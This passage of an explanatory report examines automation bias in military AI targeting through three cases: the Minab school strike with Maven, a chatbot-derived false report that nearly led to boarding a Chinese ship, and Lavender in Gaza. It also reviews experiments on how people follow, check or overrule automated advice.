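That wording doesn't establish that AI nominated the school. Software may have picked the site out of a large pool, people may have proposed it and software only ranked it, or a planner may have recommended it using Maven as a display. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not show an AI system deciding on its own to attack the school. According to Klare, officials told The New York Times in March that the error was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology" and blamed human error in wartime. The officials who described the internal investigation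 in September put more weight on AI, saying that some Central Command staff had relied on it too much.

The two assessments are compatible. The wrong label was years older than the war and would have misled a planner working with paper lists. People who had reviewed the building at a slower pace had also missed the change. However, some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, so when it flagged nothing about Minab, they had a reason to think that nothing was wrong. If that is why nobody looked further, it was an omission error and a clear case of automation bias.

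The investigators do not know why the staff expected this. Palantir told the newspaper that it was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in it, and that nothing showed its software was to blame. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. The contract therefore made people responsible for checking the age of a record, but some of them believed the machine did it. At Minab, possibly nobody was checking, whereas on the McCain somebody did have the steering, although nobody on the bridge knew who.

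US doctrine leaves the decision to strike with commanders and also offers them an optional check called target vetting, in which specialists verify the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder says it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting process. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected profession and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill posts.

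The Pentagon had also built up teams to reduce civilian harm after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut most of them. According to the Los Angeles Times, several teams shrank by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people in all, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders chose not to involve them in planning. Such a review was customary but not mandatory. It would have included mapping the civilian surroundings, the kind of work most likely to reveal a school, though the officials could not say whether it would have raised questions.

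### The inquiry and the changes to Maven

The Pentagon has not released its findings on the Iran school strike. It opened the full investigation in March, and officials told reporters in September that it had been nearly complete for months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying a CNN report, had already described a delay. In October, advisers to Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the US elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to submit the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

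In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and at a second site, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The law requires this of an attacker whatever software it uses. The mission's report is not binding.

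Central Command changed its procedures before the inquiry had finished. Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* also reports tighter targeting procedures and more AI checks of intelligence. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране* gives more detail, but it is a weaker source because it is a Russian report that relays Bloomberg's through the agency RIA. It lists new public data on where civilians are, dozens of adjustments to Maven, and extra checks on what a building is used for. It also reports that some defence officials and experts privately think another Minab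 is still quite likely.

The added checks address the right fault. Some of the evidence that the site was a school was public, and a program can compare a thousand database entries with public maps faster than any staff could. But the only published evidence that the checks work is one unnamed person's remark that they caught some anomalies. The remark doesn't show how many errors they missed, or how many of their warnings were false alarms, which would lead users to ignore the rest.

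Before Minab, staff wrongly thought Maven would warn them about old data. Now that it is meant to, they have better grounds for relying on the absence of a warning and less reason to open the photograph themselves, which is another example of Bainbridge's irony. The change would be safer if Central Command kept a human check that did not depend on Maven's result. For instance, analysts could examine a random sample of the targets that the software had passed. That would also produce an error rate, which nobody has published.

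### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that a false intelligence report had nearly led US forces to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. CNN cited four unnamed sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence connected with the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined secret signals intelligence with public sources and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which officers treated like any other. Boarding teams were getting ready and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely,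 discovered the chatbot's part in it, and called off the operation. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias. That seems right for the analyst, who made an error of commission. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told him that there have always been bad intelligence officers, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident and harder to see where the information came from.

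The commanders made a different mistake. They did not know that a machine had produced the finding, so they trusted it as a colleague's report, as the air defence officer on Vincennes trusted his operators. The analyst had formatted the chatbot's answer as an ordinary report, which removed any sign that it needed a different kind of check. A line stating that a chatbot had drawn the conclusion would have taken almost no effort to add and might have prompted a closer look days earlier.

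In this case, a human check caught the error before anyone boarded the ship. The operation took long enough to prepare for somebody to reread the report, and several groups of people had to act before it could do harm. A Tomahawk attack leaves less opportunity for such a check. One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's guess about how China would have responded. It is unknown whether the military has changed anything since. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the Pentagon did not comment to CNN, and that CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before and the armed forces had no common standard for catching them.

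### Bias, bad data and commanders' choices

In each case, a person approved the action or was about to. The table lists what probably went wrong before that point. The Lavender entries rely on the sources' account, which the Israeli military denies.

| Case | Automation bias | Wrong information | Choices by commanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Officers treated its output like a human decision | About 10% of the names | No duty to check; high limits on civilian deaths |
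| Minab school | Some staff expected Maven to flag old data | A military label years out of date | Rushed target list; civilian-harm review left out |
| Chinese ship | The analyst accepted the chatbot's conclusion | The chatbot's false conclusion | No common standard for checking AI output |

Each column calls for a different remedy. Training people to question a machine might have helped the analyst. It would have done less at Minab, because a sceptical officer who checked the official database would have found the same wrong label. In Gaza, according to the sources, officers had permission to approve a target even if they doubted it.

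The main cause also differs from case to case. At Minab it seems to be the outdated record, because without it there would have been no target, while the reliance on Maven and the missing reviews explain why no one corrected the error. In Gaza the commanders' choices mattered most. They must have had some trust in Lavender to let officers adopt its lists, but that permission was a policy, and so were the limits on civilian deaths. Only in the case of the ship is one person's automation bias the main explanation, and even there the lack of a rule left that person as the only safeguard until the last hours.

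### What a reviewer can catch

Defenders of these systems point to the person who approves each attack. How much protection that person gives depends on two quantities that neither military has published, the time spent on each target and the share of errors caught. An invented example shows how they interact. It assumes the following:

- Software suggests 1,000 targets for one day's attacks.
- 10% of them, or 100, are wrong. This is the rate that Keating cites for Lavender. There is no published rate for Maven.
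- Each reviewer works for 12 hours on nothing else, and one reviewer examines each target.
- Reviewers never reject a correct target.

The time available per target is the number of reviewers multiplied by 720 minutes and divided by 1,000.

| Reviewers | Minutes per target |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 14.4 |
| 50 | 36 |

If the planners had three days to review the list, each figure would triple. At the 20 seconds per target that +972's source described, a single reviewer could approve all 1,000 targets in less than six hours. The first day of a campaign is probably the hardest. The 38 days in Iran averaged about 342 targets a day, which would have given 20 reviewers 42 minutes per target.

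The number of wrong attacks then depends on how many of the 100 errors the reviewers find.

| Errors caught | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 8.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1% |

Even reviewers who catch 90% of errors would approve ten attacks on the wrong place or person in a day, and they would have to catch 99% to reduce that to one. In every case in the table, a commander could truthfully say that a human had approved each attack.

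More review time catches more errors only if the reviewer can see something that contradicts the suggestion. A reviewer of the Minab site might have noticed the soccer pitch within a minute of opening a recent satellite image, but could have spent all 14 minutes on the database label alone and learned nothing. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. Even an image that old could have shown the changes, since the walls and entrances were in place by 2017.

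The same problem limits a second reviewer. Suppose two people check every target and each catches half the errors. If their mistakes are independent, the second catches half of what the first missed, leaving 25 wrong targets instead of 50. If both rely on the same outdated record, the second misses the same errors and 50 remain. Without extra staff, each reviewer also has only half as long to check each target. Several stages of review, like those the Minab site passed through, can therefore add much less safety than one would expect from their number. Better data is a more reliable improvement. If only 5% of the suggestions were wrong, one reviewer who caught half the errors would leave 25 wrong targets, with no extra staff.

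Careful reviewers will also reject some good targets. Suppose a commander wants 1,000 strikes in a day and 900 of the proposed targets are correct. If reviewers wrongly reject one in ten of those, the commander loses 90 good strikes. The commander will notice that loss immediately, while wrong approvals may take months to come to light. This gives the commander a reason to prefer quick reviewers, even if nobody in the chain trusts the machine too much.

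Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 doubted that human approval is enough. Summers (2026) goes further in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, arguing that Western militaries cannot keep their present standard of oversight if they use AI targeting at machine speed. He wants allied governments to agree now on which judgments should remain human, and to use the technology to improve oversight as well as speed.

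Summers also describes a division of work in British targeting doctrine that the arithmetic leaves out. A legal adviser assesses whether an attack would be lawful, and a policy adviser assesses whether it would be wise, considering for example its effect on allies or on local people whose cooperation the force needs. The reviewers in the example check only whether the software identified the target correctly, so they would count an attack on a correctly identified junior militant, at home with 15 civilians, among the 900 that need no correction.

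## Experiments on whether people follow a machine's target advice

Investigators can ask why a few officers approved the Minab target, but they can't determine how often other officers would have done the same. Experimenters can answer that kind of question by giving many people the same wrong advice and counting how many follow it. Psychologists developed the method in simulated cockpits in the 1990s, and political scientists have since applied it to pictures of military aircraft. In these experiments the person always makes the final decision. Other experiments vary who makes it.

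### The cockpit experiments

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, worked with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick on the experiment that gave the field its usual measure. *Automation*, her final report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students sat at a computer that simulated some of a pilot's work. They used a joystick to stay lined up with a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. Across eight sessions of just over eight minutes each, 100 such events required a response.

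Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges never were. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of them (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). One of them followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

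Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported these error rates as cause for alarm about cockpit automation. It left out that the students with the aid did better overall:

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 correct | 71.9 correct |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.6 noticed | 5.8 noticed |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 instructions resisted | No instructions to resist |
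| All 100 | 88.7 correct | 83.7 correct |

The aid was right on 88 events, and the students using it were right on 88.7 on average, barely more than the aid alone, even though they also had perfectly accurate instruments. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how serious each mistake is. Every event in the simulator counted the same, but for an air-defence crew one wrongful launch could outweigh many extra correct responses.

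The students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating it does not explain why they followed it. Those who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and so did those who believed it made them more accurate. These correlations can't show whether the beliefs or the errors came first, but they suggest that a person can have a modest opinion of a machine and still stop checking it. Telling officers the error rate of a targeting system may therefore not be enough to calibrate their reliance on it.

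Professional pilots made the same kind of error. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire that they could check. Nearly all of them shut down an engine, though they said on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough evidence to do so.

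*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the machine without consulting contrary evidence that is easily available. In the strong form, they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. The article likens the weak form to complacency and associates it with negligence. An engine shutdown alone doesn't show which form occurred, but the remedy depends on the form. Putting the contrary evidence in the middle of the screen should help a pilot who did not look at it, but would do little for one who looked and deferred to the computer.

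### Accountability and training

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether holding airline pilots accountable for their decisions would improve their performance in simulated flights. It made no significant difference, but pilots who said they already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same result for students and commercial pilots. The two papers may describe the same pilots, so they are not necessarily independent evidence. Conscientious pilots are also likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments, so feeling accountable may not cause the checking.

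A later experiment, in conditions more like combat, had a more encouraging result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, students identified targets in a simulation with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those the experimenters had made accountable. Perhaps the accountable students relied less on the poor aid. The experiment had only 52 students spread over four conditions, so the result needs repeating before anyone bases a procedure on it.

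According to *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022), users of a system far more capable than themselves may correctly feel that they contribute little, and may interfere more than they should. Managers tend to overrate users' contribution and may blame them for a bad outcome when they were right to trust the system. An officer who expects that blame has a reason to override good advice.

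Skitka's team tested other remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. They told one group that it could check the aid's instructions and another that it must. They told a third group to check and also taught it about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Having a partner, seeing the word and being ordered to check made no measurable difference. Only the teaching about errors helped, and students who received it followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 in the group told that it could check. The teaching did not reduce the number of events they missed when the aid was silent.

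The result for pairs is limited evidence about a second reviewer, because only one partner pressed the buttons while the other was supposed to watch the screen and do multiplication problems. It shows that adding a busy colleague does not help, which is still relevant to a crowded operations room. The finding that ordering people to check did not work is more relevant to targeting, because the Israeli military answered the reports about Lavender by pointing to directives that require an independent examination of each target. Officers may obey such directives more faithfully than students earning course credit, who face no discipline for ignoring an instruction, but the experiment is a reason to ask for evidence that officers do.

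Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that helps to explain why the word "Verify" failed. It found that the most effective designs get people to think critically about the machine's output and check it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or take too much effort to follow can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. One way to require independent thought is to withhold the machine's answer until the person has recorded their own.

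### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

In the largest experiment on military advice, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. They described the experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which a journal published in 2024.

Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided from features such as the shape of its tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They did five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of ten or seven seconds. After most answers they received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the experimenters described either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. Participants could then keep or change their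 answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They followed human advice more readily when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and AI advice more readily otherwise. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised the rate of switching by only 1.7 percentage points for AI advice and 1.6 points for human advice, while harder rounds raised it by about four points.

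Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no background in AI to distrust it, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject overestimate how much they know. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice followed the expected curve:

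| Measure of background in AI | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The evidence for the downward half of the curve comes from few people. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions fully correctly, and three quarters scored below about 0.31 on the combined index, which runs from 0 to 1. The coefficients Horowitz and Kahn report imply that their fitted curve peaks at about 0.42, though the unadjusted rates peak earlier, near the average score. On the fitted curve, most respondents were therefore in the range where more background went with more reliance. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could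 make novices rely on it more, but a survey comparing different people can't establish how a course would change any one person's reliance.

Switching answers was also not always an error, since half of the advice was right. Horowitz and Kahn therefore checked separately whether people's switches improved their answers. Among those who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that went from wrong to right, rather than right to wrong, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. Compared with the curve, this is better evidence that knowledge improves judgment about when to rely on a machine.

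Many participants could barely do the task. In practice, with no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to follow an adviser described as extensively tested, so some of what looks like automation bias in the aircraft survey may be reasonable deference. Skitka's students, by contrast, knew their gauges were perfect, so following a wrong instruction was plainly a mistake.

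However, the 23% figure probably understates how readily people deferred to the advice. Because the advice was right only by chance, it contradicted the participant's first answer about half the time, however skilled the participant was. If people seldom changed an answer that the adviser had just confirmed, they switched in nearly half of the disagreements. Participants had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas users of a targeting system usually see the machine's suggestion first and have no answer of their own to defend.

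### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against the aircraft's visible features.

| | Cadets | Public |
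|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Average background in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was correct and so could not be wrongly followed. The estimates of 8.3% and 18.2% are more informative because they cover only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and they adjust for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and trust in it. Their margins of error, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

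The true gap may be larger, because only participants whose first answer was right could be misled, and cadets probably started with more right answers. If both groups did as well in the easier rounds as they did during practice, the public abandoned a correct answer about a third of the time when the AI contradicted it, and the cadets about a tenth of the time.

Cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young members of the public hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of calibrated trust. Paying attention to such descriptions is generally the right habit, but it did not help the cadets in this experiment because both kinds of adviser were right equally often.

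Kahn and colleagues think military education and AI training probably explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Their analysis gives this only limited support, because neither background in AI nor trust in it predicts who followed wrong advice after controlling for who was a cadet. Cadets may also differ because of how the academy selects applicants or how seriously future officers take an exercise in identifying enemies. Skill could be another cause, since cadets were far better at the task and the analysis adjusts for skill only with scores from five practice rounds, which are a crude measure. The cadets were also all at one American academy in 2025, whereas the public sample came from nine countries in 2022. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap does not matter because the task requires no knowledge of technology, but people's readiness to believe an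 AI could still have changed in that time.

The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. Both groups appear to have rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them readier to accept good advice. But they define following advice as changing one's answer to match it, and their totals appear to include rounds in which the participant already agreed. If 702 people each answer five easier rounds and get AI advice in four of every nine, the total, including advice that matched their first answer, should be about 1,560, which is close to the 1,592 in the results.

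A person who already agrees with correct advice has no reason to change his answer. Cadets received correct AI advice in about 258 of the easier rounds. If their first answers were right as often as during practice, they already agreed with the advice about 200 times, which would account for most of the 229 cases counted as rejections. The study is therefore weak evidence of how common aversion is in either group. Its warning that aversion can be as harmful as bias, which it illustrates with Flight 655, may be correct but needs other evidence.

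The study has further limits, some of which Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. It measured only commission errors, because participants could not revise an answer unless they received advice, so it can't show how often cadets would make an omission error like the one suspected at Minab. Cadets are not yet officers, and only 45% of those invited took part, for a small bonus in a course. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and participants faced neither enemy fire nor pressure to move on to the next target. Only 20 of their answers counted as automation bias, so a few different choices would noticeably change the rate.

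The advice was also a single word, "friendly" or "enemy". A chatbot like the one behind the report on the Chinese ship gives reasons in fluent prose. Those reasons might persuade people more than a bare label, or they might give people more to find fault with, and the cadets' results do not show which.

Kahn and colleagues say their experiment provides the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Earlier surveys they cite asked about attitudes and found that some military respondents trusted AI in principle but were conservative about its proper use and oversight. The airline pilots who shut down an engine had held a similarly prudent view, so the cadets' behaviour in the task is more valuable evidence than their opinions. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with non-commissioned officers, other services and officers later in their careers.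 They also propose laboratory experiments with teams, to test what happens when procedures call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants.

### Why better advice is harder to supervise

Better advice may not reduce the need for these remedies. In a 2016 systematic review quoted by Kahn and colleagues, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that, across the experiments that tested this, people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was "constantly highly accurate" than with one whose accuracy varied between high and low. The experiments compared steady with varying performance, so they don't show that a consistently poor aid keeps people alert. A plausible explanation is that people keep checking an aid when they see it sometimes do badly, but come to see checking as a waste of time when it is almost always right.

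This does not contradict the combat identification experiment, in which students made more errors with the aid that was right 60% of the time. An aid that is wrong more often gives its user more chances to make errors. The review instead concerned how people deal with an aid's mistakes when they occur.

A hypothetical example shows why this matters for targeting. Suppose reviewers catch half of the errors when one suggestion in ten is wrong, but only a tenth of them when they are used to one in a hundred being wrong.

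| Situation | Wrong suggestions per 1,000 | Caught | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right 90% of the time | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Aid right 99% of the time | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| The better aid falls to 90%, reviewers' habits unchanged | 100 | 10 | 90 |

On an ordinary day the better aid is clearly preferable, because its reviewers approve nine wrong targets instead of 50. But they catch only one error in 1,000 suggestions, so they contribute almost nothing to that result. When a stale database, an enemy's deception or something else degrades the aid, they approve nearly twice as many wrong targets as the reviewers of the worse aid. A commander who saw only the ordinary days would have no warning of this and might reasonably conclude from the low error rate that his reviewers were doing well.

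The catch rates in the example are guesses, and the real ones would depend on the task. The reasoning also assumes that reviewers do not notice the decline quickly. They might notice it if wrong suggestions suddenly became ten times as common and some were obvious. A gradual decline would be harder to spot, as would plausible errors, such as an outdated label that marks a school as a military site.

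If visible mistakes keep people checking, a commander could plant known errors among the targets that reviewers see and record how many they catch. This would give reviewers a reason to look at every target. One danger is that a planted target might reach a weapon. The planted errors would also have to resemble real ones, since a reviewer who learned to spot the test items could pass every test and still miss a real error like the one at Minab.

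## Experiments that changed who decides, the operator or the machine

The students, pilots and cadets in those experiments always made the final decision, so the results can't show whether dividing the work differently would have led to fewer errors. Other researchers have varied how much the machine does, whether it waits for approval, or how many machines one person supervises. Most of them used simulated drones or missiles, because armed forces hoped that one operator could eventually run several vehicles. Their results give some support to the idea that changing how control is divided can reduce automation bias, but much less evidence about mode confusion, which few of them measured.

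### Choosing a missile with and without advice

In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that a controller could redirect in flight. A single strike might involve 128 missiles, and the Navy wanted some of them to circle until a target appeared. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether software should recommend which missile to send.

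The participants were 64 engineering undergraduates who had about 90 minutes of training and passed a quiz on the display, a printed table of the missiles that could reach each target and the time left to redirect them. Each student solved two problems, one with symbols rating the candidate missiles and one without. For half the students, the top-rated missile was the wrong choice because an intelligence report contained information the software could not take into account.

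The ratings made the students significantly faster but did not significantly change how many answers they got right overall. When the ratings were wrong, the students made significantly more errors. They also decided just as quickly when the advice conflicted with the intelligence as when it did not, which suggests that many never stopped to resolve the conflict. But the problems with wrong advice were also the ones with an awkward intelligence report to weigh, so they may have been harder. Cummings and Guerlain accept that their results do not prove the advice caused the errors.

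They still chose a cautious design. The software would find every missile with enough fuel and the right warhead, because searching through 128 missiles would overwhelm a person. The controller would then choose among those missiles without a recommendation. On the ten-point scale of automation, the search was at level 7 and the choice was at level 1.

### Consent and exception

A hypothetical example shows when the choice between management by consent and management by exception matters. Suppose software proposes 100 actions, ten of them wrong, and the operator has time to examine only 60. He finds half the errors among those he examines and never rejects a correct proposal.

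| | Correct actions taken | Wrong actions taken | Correct actions that lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 54 | 3 | 36 |
| Exception | 90 | 7 | 0 |

The two schemes produce different results only because of the 40 proposals that nobody examined. If the operator had time for all 100, both would produce 90 correct actions and five wrong ones. For a battery under missile attack, the 36 lapsed actions could mean that missiles get through, but for a planner choosing buildings to bomb, they are mostly attacks that can wait a day.

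The example depends on the assumption that the operator is equally careful under both schemes. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) tested something close to this assumption with twelve people who each supervised one, two or four simulated drones looking for targets. They worked under manual control, consent and exception. Some had a decision aid that was always right and others one that was right 95% of the time, and the experimenters did not tell them which.

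Management by consent produced better performance than manual control or management by exception, which supports the direction the Army took when it added Weapon Safe to Patriot. Its effects on workload, awareness and trust were less clear because they depended on the number of drones and the reliability of the aid. Twelve participants are too few to settle the question, and four drones are a light load compared with a missile raid. The experiment therefore supports consent when the operator can keep up, but does not show how to handle an attack that overwhelms the operator.

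### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Cummings and Guerlain later tested a working simulation of the missile controller's job. Cummings describes two screens, one showing a map of missiles and targets with a bar for launch times, impact times and remaining fuel, and the other for retargeting and messages. The participants were 42 US Navy personnel, each responsible for 8, 12 or 16 missiles.

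With 16 missiles, operators' performance fell significantly on three separate measures, as did their situation awareness. The researchers compared this to air traffic control, where controllers' performance declines similarly when they handle 17 aircraft instead of ten or eleven. They also proposed a rule of thumb that performance drops once an operator is busy more than 70% of the time. If 12 missiles is a safe load, a strike with 128 of them needs 11 controllers. At 16 missiles each, it would need only eight, and a commander would be tempted to use the smaller number. The participants were serving sailors, but none had experience operating the new missile, so the limit might rise with practice.

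A common way of estimating such limits uses two quantities, the time a vehicle can safely run by itself and the time it then needs from the operator:

Number of vehicles = 1 + (time running alone ÷ time needing attention)

One person could manage ten drones if each ran alone for nine minutes and then needed one minute of attention. But the formula assumes that the operator attends to each drone immediately. If a drone usually waits half a minute first, the denominator rises from one minute to a minute and a half, and the limit falls to seven.

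Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that including the time vehicles spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted number of vehicles one operator could control by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from loss of situation awareness, when the operator did not realise that a vehicle needed him. They expected management by exception to shorten the queue, since vehicles no longer had to wait for permission, but the estimate was still 36% lower than it would have been without waiting.

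The remaining delay is most serious for weapons. Under management by exception, a drone acts unless the operator objects. A delay in noticing an error may only waste fuel on a surveillance mission, but with weapons it would let a wrong attack go ahead. A commander who adopts management by exception so that one person can handle more vehicles therefore increases both the number of unexamined actions and the harm each can do.

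In a related simulation, each operator supervised four drones sent to destroy air defences, with increasing amounts of decision support. Cummings and Mitchell found that when workload was low, operators' strategies hardly changed as the support increased. Testing a new aid on a quiet day may therefore show little about how people will use it during an attack.

Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a mission in which one supervisor oversaw 100 ground and air robots. An algorithm estimated that the supervisor's workload was normal 95% of the time. The longest overload in one segment lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, about as long as the captain of the Vincennes had to decide whether to fire.

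The swarm result does not contradict the limit of 16 missiles, because Cummings and Guerlain measured how well operators performed, while the swarm study estimated how busy the supervisor was. A supervisor can have a comfortable workload because the robots need little help, or because the supervisor has stopped checking them. A fair comparison would add wrong targets to the swarm's suggestions and count how many the supervisor noticed.

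### Better ordinary performance, worse recovery

Giving a machine more of the work usually improves results while it functions, and makes people worse at taking over when it stops. Christopher Wickens and Linda Onnasch call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the main evidence for it, a 2014 meta-analysis that pooled 18 experiments. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

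The meta-analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment from less to more automated. A system counted as more automated if it did more within one stage of a task, or if it took over a later stage, such as deciding as well as analysing. They calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking of the results. A correlation of +1 means that every increase in automation went with an increase in the result, and -1 means that every increase went with a decrease.

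| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | -0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | -0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | -0.24 |

The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. The method also ignored effect sizes, because few of the original papers reported them, so a small but significant difference counted as much as a large one. The table shows that the trade-off exists in these experiments, but not how much performance anyone would gain or lose.

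The trade-off between ordinary performance and performance after a breakdown was sharpest when automation moved from analysing the situation to choosing an action. In an air-defence battery, software of the first kind labels a track as a missile, and software of the second kind also recommends shooting it down. In the six experiments that compared the two kinds of system, the correlation between the degree of automation and ordinary performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to -0.90.

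The proposed explanation is that choosing an action forces a person to keep track of the situation, much as people remember an answer better if they have worked it out. An officer who only approves the computer's choice of which track to engage can do so without knowing where the tracks are, and would then struggle to take over if the computer stopped. The meta-analysts therefore recommended keeping people involved in deciding and acting wherever a failed takeover would be serious. They rejected the simpler rule that a medium level of automation is best, since they found no level that had the benefits without any drawbacks.

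The correlation of -0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. Their correlations were -0.82 and -1, and two of the meta-analysts had worked on both experiments. The finding is plausible and fits Bainbridge's argument about lost skills, but it needs confirmation from other laboratories.

The evidence from the 18 experiments also concerns automation breakdowns more than wrong advice. One experiment compared three aids for a supervisory task, each more automated than the last. People struggled to return to manual work only after using the most automated aid, but complacency and automation bias appeared with all three. A plausible reason is that a person who accepts a wrong diagnosis will go on to choose the wrong action. If so, leaving the choice with operators would preserve their skills but would not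 protect them from a false label, such as the one on the school in Minab.

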